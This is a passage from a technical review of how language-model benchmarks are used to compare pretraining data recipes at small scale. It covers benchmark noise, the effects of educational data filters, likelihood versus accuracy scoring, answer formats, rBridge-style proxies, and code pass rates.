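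Much of that difference in noise probably comes from test length. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models that were identical except for their random starting values. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge, which has fewer than 1,200, and 1.11 points on HumanEval, which has 164. If chance affected each question independently, noise would shrink with the square root of the number of questions, and ARC-Challenge would be about three times as noisy as HellaSwag, compared with the 3.8 times measured.

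Longer tests aren't always better at separating small models. When Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of questions, some benchmarks improved little beyond about 1,000 questions. A subset of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions ranked recipes more accurately than all of MMLU. The study's largest test, about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, was noisier than 300 ARC-Easy questions.

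The signal also depends on which models are compared. A single very bad recipe can widen the largest gap without making the good recipes easier to tell apart. For larger models, Heineman and colleagues compared open models that different developers had trained with similar amounts of compute. HellaSwag had the highest ratio of any individual benchmark, 39.8, among models trained with about as much compute as a 1.5B model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Those models differ in much more than their data, so HellaSwag's narrow gaps in DataDecide may be due as much to the 25 recipes as to the test.

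The best benchmark also changes with model size. HellaSwag's ratio falls to 8.2 around the compute of a 32B model, where the scores are closer together. MBPP's ratio rises from 0.9 at the 1.5B scale to 5.1 at the 7B scale.

### Cases that fit badly

The five benchmarks in the table other than HellaSwag rank in the same order by ordinary-score ratio as by decision accuracy. HellaSwag has the second-highest ratio, but accuracy on it ranks recipes less reliably than accuracy on MMLU or ARC-Challenge. Switching to bits-per-byte raises HellaSwag's ratio by only a quarter but eliminates most of the wrongly ordered pairs of recipes.

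Model size may be part of the reason. The ratios come from 1B models, while those decision accuracies come from 150M models. HellaSwag accuracy carries little information about recipes until models reach a certain size, so its ratio may be much lower at 150M.

Other tests fit even worse. SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, has a ratio of 23.8 with its ordinary score, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, has a ratio of 27.9. Both ratios are higher than ARC-Easy's, but 150M models order only 60% of recipe pairs correctly on SQuAD and 68% on TriviaQA. With bits-per-byte, BoolQ has almost the same ratio as ARC-Easy but ranks recipes far less accurately.

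A high ratio means that repeating the experiment would probably rank the recipes in much the same order, but that order can still change as models grow. Such changes would explain the failures on BoolQ and SQuAD, although nobody has shown that they are the cause.

It would also explain why higher ratios help so little once noise is low. With bits-per-byte, the ratios in the table range from 14.9 for HellaSwag to 64.6, but all six benchmarks rank recipes about equally well.

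Checkpoint noise also doesn't include variation from the experimenter's choices. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six Norwegian 2B models, each trained on a different dataset, in two ways. One ranking used accuracy in the cloze format. The other used the probability of the correct answer in the letter format, and also combined the scores differently. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, so they agreed on only 3 of the 15 pairs of models.

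Training settings such as the learning rate can also affect how well a benchmark seems to separate small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) tried many random combinations of settings on models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Small models are therefore easier to train badly. If a fixed setting suits one recipe better than another, the resulting gap in scores can look like a real difference between the recipes, even when the scores are steady between checkpoints.

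### Why data filters move some tests more than others

Many recent data recipes use a classifier to select educational web pages. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, and trained a classifier to predict the ratings. Keeping only pages with a rating of at least 3 reduced the dataset from 15 trillion to 1.3 trillion tokens.

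The team then trained 1.7B models on 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. The rating instructions had emphasized grade-school and middle-school knowledge, which is close to what ARC tests. The team chose the cutoff of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, show the contrast with HellaSwag more directly. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens selected in different ways:

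| Training text | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text with basic cleaning | 30.3 | 62.2 | 34.0 | 57.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 71.9 | 42.3 | 56.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, rebalanced by topic and format | 34.2 | 72.2 | 43.3 | 62.5 |

The filter alone raises the ARC scores by 8 to 10 points and MMLU by 4, while HellaSwag falls by 1.5. Other experiments show a similar pattern. In *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), unfiltered FineWeb and two filtered versions give HellaSwag scores within a point of each other, although one of the filters significantly improves MMLU and ARC scores. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu gives better results on MMLU and ARC than DCLM, while DCLM does better on HellaSwag. It attributes this to DCLM's more varied and conversational text.

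To find out which kinds of text help on each benchmark, Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. They trained hundreds of 50M-parameter models on random mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts bits-per-byte on MMLU and HellaSwag from the mixture. The mixture predicted to be best for MMLU raises the share of science and technology from 4% to 26%, and of academic writing from 3% to 17%. The one for HellaSwag raises home and hobbies from 6% to 17% and tutorials from 4% to 20%, and cuts science and technology by about half. This fits HellaSwag's origins in video captions and how-to articles.

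FineWeb-Edu's filter almost quadruples the share of text about science and technology and halves the share about home and hobbies. Wettig and colleagues matched the filtered data's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. This produced 73% of the filter's gain on MMLU, so most of the gain seems to come from the mix of topics and formats rather than from choosing better pages within each category.

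The gaps between HellaSwag scores depend on which training recipes are compared, so they are not always narrow. With the mixture designed for both MMLU and HellaSwag, in the last row of the table, HellaSwag scores are 6.5 points higher than with the plain filter. Computing signal across all nine recipes in that experiment gives 0.12 for both HellaSwag and MMLU, 0.16 for ARC-Easy and 0.24 for ARC-Challenge.

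The formatting of training text also affects scores. Penedo and colleagues found that removing lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark improved HellaSwag scores, even though this rule has little to do with subject matter. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports that a different educational filter improved ARC and HellaSwag most, by roughly three to five points each. However, the baseline already contained FineWeb-Edu, which yields weak HellaSwag scores, and one version of the new mixture added general web text from DCLM.

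Subject matter may explain the gaps in DataDecide, but this remains a conjecture. Five of the 25 recipes use either FineWeb-Edu or its classifier, which may be why the recipes' ARC-Easy scores are so spread out. Recalculating the signal without those five would be a simple test. The recipes also contain different amounts of code, which may help bits-per-byte separate them on MBPP.

The mechanism is also uncertain. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares the vocabulary of benchmarks with that of training sets. ARC-Easy's vocabulary matches FineWeb-Edu's more closely than DCLM's, and the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scores higher, at 56% compared with 50%. Two datasets are too few to show that shared vocabulary causes the difference.

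### Dropping the noisiest questions

One remedy is to keep only the parts of a benchmark that separate models well. Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of each of MMLU's 57 subjects, then built a shorter test by adding subjects in order from the highest ratio to the lowest. A version with 16 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full benchmark, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

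With 300 pairs of recipes, a gain of 2.6 points is about eight more correct decisions. The gain may be smaller on other recipes, because the team apparently used the same recipes to select the subjects and measure the improvement. The shorter test also predicts the 1B ranking on only its own 16 subjects, so a developer who cares about all of MMLU would still need to check that the same recipes do best on the other 41.

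Low-ratio subjects may contain more bad questions. An earlier project, MMLU Redux, checked MMLU for mistakes such as wrong answer keys. In 20 subjects, at least 5% of the questions had errors, and 10 of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence, because two random sets of 20 subjects would share 7 on average, and 10 or more about 8% of the time.

Ettinger and colleagues applied the same idea to whole benchmarks when developing Olmo 3. They measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13B model, and signal on ten other base models with similar training compute. As a result, they dropped BoolQ, on which models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no, and replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where possible. They kept CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's output, because it measures a distinct skill,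 but left it out of the average score because it was too noisy.

### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints also reduces noise. If the noise is independent between checkpoints, averaging five of them divides its standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 1.5, the chance of choosing the worse of two recipes one point apart would fall from 32% to 15%.

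Averaging checkpoints produces much smaller gains on individual benchmarks. Using bits-per-byte and 60M-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues found that averaging five checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on HellaSwag from 92.4% to 94.0%. On MMLU and both parts of ARC, accuracy changed by 0.1 percentage points or less, and the reported figures for MBPP and HumanEval are the same with and without averaging. These scores already had little noise, and averaging can't correct for an unlucky seed or for recipes whose ranking changes as models grow.

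Averaging the small models' checkpoints helps more when a developer combines many benchmarks into one score. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, it raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% with bits-per-byte, and from 62.2% to 77.3% with the ordinary scores. On 20 of the 30 benchmarks, it also reduced the error in forecasting a 13B model's score.

Averaging scores across checkpoints also helps during training, when a developer who wants to stop unpromising runs early has to guess from partly trained models which recipe will finish ahead. Heineman and colleagues smoothed each run's scores with a moving average that gives recent checkpoints more weight. At almost every point in training, the smoothed scores predicted the final ranking of the recipes better than the latest checkpoint's scores alone.

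## Why is multiple-choice accuracy less regular than likelihood, and what can replace it?

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. With more training compute, the probability of the correct answer rises fairly steadily on most questions. But the wrong answers often gain probability too, and sometimes one of them overtakes the correct answer. On some tests, developers can therefore use small models to rank data recipes for a large model more accurately if they measure only the likelihood of the correct answer. This advantage disappears as the small models approach the large model's size. For very small models, the best results so far come from measuring how well they predict worked solutions written by a much stronger model.

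### From likelihood to right or wrong

A scorer gets from a model's probabilities to its accuracy in three steps. The starting point is the log-likelihood of the correct answer, log P(c\*), where c\* is the correct option and P is its probability among all the texts that the model could produce next. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself. Next, the scorer divides this by the combined probability of the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share:

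$$\text{share}(c^*) = \frac{P(c^*)}{\sum_{c} P(c)}$$

Finally, the scorer marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual questions through these steps to find where the regularity is lost. They used five families of open models, including Pythia and OLMo, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. For each question and model family, they calculated how closely the score at each step correlates with training compute.

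On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect a rank correlation. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

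On ARC-Challenge, most of the regularity disappears when the wrong answers enter the calculation, one step before each answer is marked right or wrong. All-or-nothing marking may also contribute, since a tiny change in probability can flip an answer between right and wrong.

### How a better model gets a question wrong

Suppose a smaller and a larger model assign these probabilities to the four options of a made-up question:

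| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Wrong answer 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| All four | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The remaining probability goes to texts that aren't on the list. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability, which raises its log-likelihood by one bit. But the correct answer's share of the probability on the listed answers falls from 50% to 40%, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

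This could happen if a model learns which words suit a topic before it learns which of them answers the question. With the question about the Earth's core, for instance, training on more geology might make both "iron" and "magma" more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues found that correct and wrong answers usually gain probability together as compute grows, but for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

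Some researchers replace accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit. It adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = (1 - \text{share}(c^*))^2 + \sum_{c \neq c^*} \text{share}(c)^2$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, rises from 0.34 to 0.62 in the example, so it also makes the larger model look worse. It removes the sudden flip between right and wrong, but it is calculated from the shares, which don't preserve the original probabilities. A model that gave the four options probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 would have the same Brier score as the smaller model in the table, even though it would give the correct answer ten times the probability.

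Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over thousands of questions as random errors do, because a shift between wrong answers matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. The larger model in the table gives the wrong answers a total probability of 0.06. If it spread this evenly, each would get 0.02 and the model would choose the correct answer. The average probability of the wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Whether anyone can do this reliably is an open question.

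This evidence concerns growth in compute within a model family, so it doesn't directly show that likelihood is better for ranking data recipes. Accuracy also measures whether a model ranks the correct answer above plausible alternatives, which is what a multiple-choice test is supposed to measure. The likelihood of the correct answer alone leaves that out.

### Why MMLU scores jump in the letter format

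The letter format also requires the model to connect each letter with the answer beside it. Until the model can do that, the probabilities of A, B, C and D contain almost no information about its knowledge of the subject.

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues measured the effect on their ten 7B models. After 210 billion training tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU in the letter format, barely above guessing, and 37.5% in the cloze format. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.57 points for letters and 0.22 for cloze. They also calculated how consistently each score rose during training, on a scale where 1 means it rose at every checkpoint. Consistency was 0.95 for cloze and 0.09 for letters.

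They then trained a 13B model for longer. Its letter-format accuracy jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then stayed above its cloze accuracy. A continuous score based on probabilities jumped at the same point, so all-or-nothing marking alone can't explain the jump.

Gu and colleagues observed a similar change in OLMo-7B-0424, an open 7B model, at around 400 billion tokens. The 6ND formula gives a training compute of about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP for the 7B model at that point and about 6.2 × 10^22 for the 13B model at its jump. These are roughly 24 and 88 times the compute used to train DataDecide's largest models. Ranking DataDecide's recipes by letter-format MMLU would therefore mean comparing models that nearly all score near chance.

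More recent work confirms that small models take a long time to learn the letter format. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a 1.5B model, reports that this difficulty mainly affects models below about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. It cites the SmolLM2 report, in which letter-format MMLU accuracy rose above chance only after 6 trillion training tokens. In *Meta-rater* (2025), every 1.3B model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, regardless of how its training data was selected.

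*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) tested 435 very small models on 2,000 MMLU questions, and every model's accuracy was within five questions of 24.2%. The probabilities differed on all 2,000 questions, but the most likely letter never changed. A model that always chooses the same letter is right only when that letter is the answer, so its accuracy depends on the answer key, not on its training data.

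The random seed can also affect when a model learns the format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on web text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near 0%, well below guessing, because the models failed to give a valid letter. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. This setup is far from ordinary training, but it suggests that near the jump, two recipes can have very different letter-format scores just because only one of the models has learned the format.

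Further training can teach the letter format fairly quickly. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* compares base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. Models with relatively little initial training, such as Llama 3.2 1B, improved considerably in the letter format, while those initially trained on more than 10 trillion tokens improved little or not at all. A base model can therefore score low in this format despite having knowledge that becomes usable after further training.

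### Does the cloze format predict the letter format?

Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for comparing training choices on small models. Across 70 models, they found a correlation of 0.92 between MMLU scores in the cloze and letter formats. But the models range from half a billion to 236 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test would separate the best of them from the worst. The high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the cloze format correctly orders two training recipes whose letter-format scores differ by a point.

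The formats also suit different tests. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families both ways, without example questions in the prompt. The average accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Letter format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

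Lee and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. HellaSwag tests whether a model can continue a text, which is what base models learn to do. Many exam questions require comparing several options to find the one that best fits a description, which a model can't do if it hasn't seen the options. Adding up to ten examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps but often didn't close them.

The strongest models Gu and colleagues tested did about as well on HellaSwag with letters as without. Their prompt included five examples and the instruction to choose the best continuation, while the prompt Lee and colleagues show has no such instruction. Some of the 34.4% probably reflects models failing to identify the task.

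HellaSwag can therefore stay in the cloze format at every model size. On MMLU and ARC, small models need the cloze format, but it misses much of what a large model can do. Llama 3 70B scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge when it answers with a letter and 69.0% in the cloze format. A developer who uses small models to choose a recipe for a large one therefore usually has to use cloze scores to predict letter scores.

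### DataDecide's four proxies

DataDecide's target metric, cloze accuracy, still depends on the wrong answers. For the small models, Magnusson and colleagues tested four continuous proxies. Each is an average over all questions in a test. The table applies them to the made-up question above, leaving out the correction for answer length:

| Proxy | Value for one question | Smaller model | Larger model |
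|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total probability | Sum over all options | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Normalized correct probability | The correct answer's share | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Margin | Correct answer minus the likeliest wrong one | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy, for comparison | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0 |

Correct probability and total probability rise, while the other proxies fall along with accuracy.

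The real results split the same way. On five of the ten tests, correct probability and total probability ranked recipes better than the other scores when the models were small, and their decision accuracy barely depended on model size. Accuracy, margin and normalized probability started lower and caught up only as the small models approached the target size. On the other five tests, all the scores ranked recipes about equally well at a given model size and improved with compute.

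Total probability works even though it also rises when a model assigns more probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it indicates how much text on the test's subject the model was trained on. The wrong answers to a science question are mostly scientific terms too, so a recipe with more science text raises the probability of all four answers. A small model can learn this vocabulary long before it can choose the correct answer. Total probability ranks recipes correctly as long as the ones that teach the vocabulary are also the ones that later teach the facts.

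The proxies also help for different statistical reasons on different benchmarks. With 150M-parameter models, correct probability does well on HellaSwag because it varies little between seeds, and on SocialIQA because it spreads the recipes' scores widely.

Over the last tenfold increase in compute before the target, accuracy and the other proxies that penalize wrong answers tend to become better predictors than correct and total probability, which sometimes get worse. This is probably because the two kinds of score have different sources of error. Accuracy is a poor guide in small models because they can hardly tell the options apart, and this problem shrinks as they grow. At the target size, accuracy is the target metric itself, so only differences between random seeds can change how the recipes rank. Correct probability differs from the target metric at every size. If a recipe makes the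 correct answer more likely but a wrong answer even more likely, correct probability and accuracy will still disagree in a larger model.

One tenth of the target's compute is slightly more than DataDecide's 300M models use, so for these recipes it makes sense to switch to accuracy somewhere above that size. It is unclear whether the same size would apply to a much larger target. If accuracy becomes useful once a model can tell the options apart, the switch should come at about the same model size whatever the target. But if usefulness depends on the distance to the target, the switch should come at a larger model size. DataDecide has only one target size, so it can't separate the two explanations.

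A continuous score can also be very repeatable across seeds yet contain almost no information about progress during training. When Madaan and colleagues replaced accuracy with probabilities, the ratio of a score's mean to its standard deviation across seeds rose on every test for which they compared the two. For letter-format MMLU, it rose from 52 to 348. But the models were still scoring at chance level on that test, and the consistency of the continuous score's rise during training was only 0.15.

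### Scoring a worked solution

All the scores so far use the short answers that come with the benchmark. Koh and colleagues, who developed rBridge, argue that these answers are poorly suited to testing small models. A base model learns from long, continuous text, which a bare exam-style answer barely resembles. If the answer's form lowers its likelihood, that likelihood is a weaker measure of whether the model has learned anything relevant.

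This is why rBridge scores the small model on reasoning written by a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. On five reasoning benchmarks, the average negative log-likelihood of this reasoning was 74.7% lower than that of the benchmarks' own answers, which suggests that the reasoning is more like the text the small model trained on. Koh and colleagues leave out phrases such as "Final Answer:", which an earlier method included although they are rare in ordinary training text.

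Some tokens in a solution matter more than others. A line break or a numbered heading contributes little to solving a problem, while a step in a calculation may be essential. rBridge therefore gives each token t a weight:

$$\text{score}(t) = -\log p_{\text{small}}(t) \times w(t)$$

Here w(t) is the probability that the stronger model gave the token, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the small model gives two tokens a probability of 1/8 each, which is a loss of 3 bits per token. If the stronger model's weights are 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, the tokens contribute 2.7 and 0.6 bits. The weighting assumes that a strong model gives the highest probabilities to the tokens on which the solution depends.

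Besides ranking DataDecide's recipes, Koh and colleagues ran a test in which they kept the data recipe fixed and varied the length of training. They trained a 1B and a 13B model on up to 3.75 trillion tokens, scored both every 250 billion tokens, and fitted curves that predict the 13B model's accuracy or pass@1 from a score of the 1B model. The table shows the share of variation that the curves explained (R²) and the average error on held-out points:

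| Score of the 1B model | ARC-Challenge: R² | ARC-Challenge: error | HumanEval: R² | HumanEval: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or pass@1 | 0.20 | 7.3 points | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| Likelihood of the benchmark's answer | 0.17 | 7.1 points | 0.69 | 2.1 points |
| Likelihood of the reasoning, unweighted | 0.95 | 1.5 points | 0.66 | 2.0 points |
| rBridge | 0.97 | 1.2 points | 0.65 | 2.0 points |

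On ARC-Challenge, nearly all the improvement comes from replacing the answer with reasoning, and the weights add little. The reasoning hardly helps on HumanEval, where the benchmark's own answer is already a full program.

The poor result for the likelihood of the ARC-Challenge answer differs from the result in DataDecide, where that kind of score is among the best proxies for small models, because the two experiments test different things. DataDecide compares recipes at the same stage of training, and a recipe's vocabulary can set it apart early. The recipe never changes in the 1B and 13B models, so the score has to track the gains from longer training.

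Koh and colleagues also tested whether a curve from one dataset works on another. They fitted the curve to 1B and 7B models trained on the first dataset, then trained a 1B model on a second dataset and predicted the accuracy of a 7B model trained on that dataset. The prediction was off by 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge but by 9.7 on CommonsenseQA. The method picked the better dataset on all five benchmarks, only one more than always choosing the first dataset would have got right.

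Generating the reasoning costs less than $10 per benchmark. Some of the solutions are wrong, but preliminary experiments showed little benefit from removing them. A bigger restriction is that rBridge requires the stronger model's token probabilities, so the reasoning can't come from human experts or from models whose developers release only text.

### Ranking recipes by common words

Patel and colleagues removed that restriction by using only the text of the solution. Their measures have the form

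$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where m is a score for each token of the solution and w is its weight. They tried ten scores, including the token's likelihood and its rank among the small model's predictions, with eight weightings. Together these make 80 measures, all of which come from running the solution through the small model once.

In the measure that ranked DataDecide's recipes most accurately, m is 1 if a token is among the small model's top five predictions and 0 otherwise, and w is the token's frequency in the whole set of solutions. Suppose the words in "the core is iron" have made-up frequencies of 5%, 0.2%, 3% and 0.1%. If only "the" and "is" are among the model's top five predictions, it gets half the words right, but its weighted score is (5 + 3)/8.3, or 96%.

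With this measure, the 4M models reached a decision accuracy of more than 85%, and at the same compute it beat rBridge almost everywhere. But Patel and colleagues had to reproduce rBridge themselves, with Llama 3.3 70B in place of GPT-4o. The two teams also ranked the recipes by different sets of tests, so their published accuracies are not directly comparable.

Patel and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model can follow a solution it couldn't have found. This is plausible for larger models, but a 4M model can follow very little, and the weighting makes the score depend mostly on common words. The score may partly reflect how much explanatory prose a recipe contains, much as total probability seems to reflect vocabulary. If so, it would work well for recipes like DataDecide's, several of which filter for educational text, and less well for recipes that differ in other ways.

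### No proxy wins everywhere

Patel and colleagues also used their 80 measures to rank finished models, and a different measure performed best at this. They use the measures to forecast scores during training as well. For the ranking, they took 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and tried to predict their order on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They chose measures using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then tested those measures on the other two benchmarks with all 18 models.

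| Method | Average Spearman correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| One measure | 0.54 |
| Three measures combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 measures combined | 0.81 |

rBridge does poorly here although it works well on DataDecide. One likely reason is that DataDecide's models of a given size differ only in data and seed, so a difference in likelihood must come from one of the two. The 18 models also differ in size, architecture and later training, all of which can change likelihoods without changing how many problems a model solves.

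The single measure that the procedure chose most often was the share of tokens that the model ranked first, with common tokens counting slightly less. The measure that worked best for DataDecide gives nearly all the weight to common tokens. In the best combination of three measures, the DataDecide measure has a negative coefficient, so if two models score the same on the other two measures, the one that does better on common tokens ranks lower. Patel and colleagues explain that nearly all of these models predict common tokens well, so they differ mainly on other tokens. But common tokens may be almost the only ones that any 4M model predicts.

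A developer therefore has to choose a proxy before knowing which one will work. When Patel and colleagues picked the best single measure using the true rankings, its correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.54 under the realistic procedure. With three measures, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.78. The 85% on DataDecide would probably also fall on new recipes. Choosing the measure on half of the recipes and testing it on the other half would show by how much.

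## Why do small models look hopeless at code, and what reveals their progress?

A programming test gives credit only for a complete program that works, so a model can improve a great deal before its score rises above zero. This progress shows up earlier in the likelihood the model assigns to a correct solution. On HumanEval and MBPP, comparing two training recipes by this likelihood in small models correctly predicts which recipe will give larger models the higher pass rate about 80% of the time. The same method fails on two mathematics tests, and nobody has established why. Once models solve some problems, their pass rates rise predictably with training compute and the number of attempts.

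### Fifty tokens in a row

Random guessing scores about zero on HumanEval, because random text almost never forms a working function. A multiple-choice test supplies the possible answers, so the model only has to pick the right one. On a programming test, the model has to write the answer itself, and a single wrong token, such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", can make the program fail.

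Suppose that a solution is 50 tokens long and that a model has the same probability p of choosing an acceptable token at each step, provided the tokens so far are acceptable. The whole program then works with probability p^50:

| Probability per token | Chance that the program works | Expected number solved out of 164 | Chance in bits (−log₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 0.002 | 16.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.8 | 7.6 |
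| 0.95 | 8% | 13 | 3.7 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 60 | 1.5 |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 makes a working program 360 times as likely, but the score only rises from zero to at most one or two solved problems. Going from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 47 solved problems. On a graph of scores, programming ability would seem to appear suddenly, although the model had been improving all along. The last column shows the same information on a logarithmic scale, where early progress is as visible as late progress.

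Real models don't make mistakes this evenly. A bad choice of method in the first line can make the whole program fail, while a good one can make the rest easy. Benchmarks also mix short, easy problems with long, hard ones, so real scores climb less abruptly than those in the table. But as in the table, large improvements at the bottom of the range still leave the score near zero.

### What 164 problems can measure

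HumanEval is also very short. A model that solves 10% of it solves about 16 problems, and the standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{164}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% range therefore runs from about 5.5% to 14.5%. With MBPP's 500 problems, the standard error is 1.3 points. Comparing two models on the same problems removes part of this error, since a hard problem tends to be hard for both. Still, each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so with one attempt per problem, a model at 1.8% has solved just one more problem than a model at 1.2%.

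Extra attempts at each problem reduce the random variation in each score, but they don't add problems to the test. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 32 programs per problem and reported both pass@1 and pass@16. Pass@16 is more sensitive to rare successes. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time counts as 0.01 of a solved problem in pass@1 and 0.15 in pass@16.

More attempts hardly help the smallest models. A model with a 0.80 chance of getting each token right would write a working program about once in 70,000 attempts. Even 200 attempts at each of HumanEval's problems, or 32,800 in all, would probably produce no success.

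Models with a billion parameters can still be too weak for HumanEval and MBPP. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) compares several designs at that size, with 20 attempts per problem, and every model solves less than 3% of each benchmark. The paper therefore leaves these pass rates out of its main comparison and uses the bits-per-byte of the correct solutions instead.

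### The likelihood of a correct program

MBPP and HumanEval both come with a reference solution for each problem, a program that passes the tests. Researchers can measure the likelihood a model assigns to this solution, just as they do for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, without having the model write code or running any. Every token contributes to the score, so the score improves as a model learns Python's grammar or common ways to write a loop, long before it can complete a function.

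Magnusson and colleagues tried this on DataDecide's 25 data recipes. When they ranked the recipes by small models' pass rates, decision accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. When they ranked them by the average probability of the reference solution, it rose to about 80%. In both cases, the target was the share of problems that the 1B models solve.

Noise in the 1B models' pass rates probably explains why this 80% is below the 95% or so that bits-per-byte achieves when it is also the target. If DataDecide's 1B models solve as few problems as the billion-parameter models above, much of their ranking by pass rate is due to chance, and even a perfect measure of programming ability in the small models would get many pairs wrong.

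Researchers now routinely report likelihood scores for code alongside pass rates. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts concepts as well as tokens, gives bits-per-byte for the reference solutions of HumanEval, MBPP and a version of MBPP in other programming languages, along with pass@1 from 32 attempts per problem. The team used a corrected version of the evaluation software's bits-per-byte calculation, which suggests that even this simple measure is easy to get wrong.

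### Is pass@1 really no better than chance?

The near-chance result seems to conflict with the decision accuracies of 74.3% on HumanEval and 68.3% on MBPP that Heineman and colleagues found for pass@1 in 150M models. The size of the small models, the presence of code in some recipes, and the treatment of ties may explain the difference.

The main claim for likelihood concerns models with only about 10 million parameters. Models that small solve no problems, while a few of the 150M models may solve one or two.

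Those few successes probably come from recipes that include code. Seven of the 25 recipes draw on a collection with dedicated code sources: three versions of Dolma 1.7, one of Dolma 1.6, and three blends of Dolma with DCLM-Baseline. Of the 300 pairs, 7 × 18 = 126 compare one of these recipes with one of the other 18. If all seven do better at programming than the other 18, a developer who knew only which recipes contained code, and guessed at random on the remaining 174 pairs, would get 126 + 87 = 213 pairs right, or 71%. Pass@1 could therefore reach about 70% even if it only separated recipes with code from those without.

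This also makes the 80% from likelihood less impressive. It is 30 points better than a coin toss, but may be only 9 points better than predicting from the recipes' ingredients alone. Recalculating decision accuracy for the 18 recipes without dedicated code would show how well likelihood separates recipes when the answer isn't obvious.

Small models that solve no problems all tie at zero, and the rule for scoring those ties can make the same benchmark look nearly useless or quite good. Suppose 15 of the 25 small models score zero. They form 105 tied pairs, which leaves 195 others, and suppose pass@1 ranks 85% of those correctly. Decision accuracy is then 85% if the analyst drops the ties, 73% if a coin flip decides them, and 55% if they all count as mistakes.

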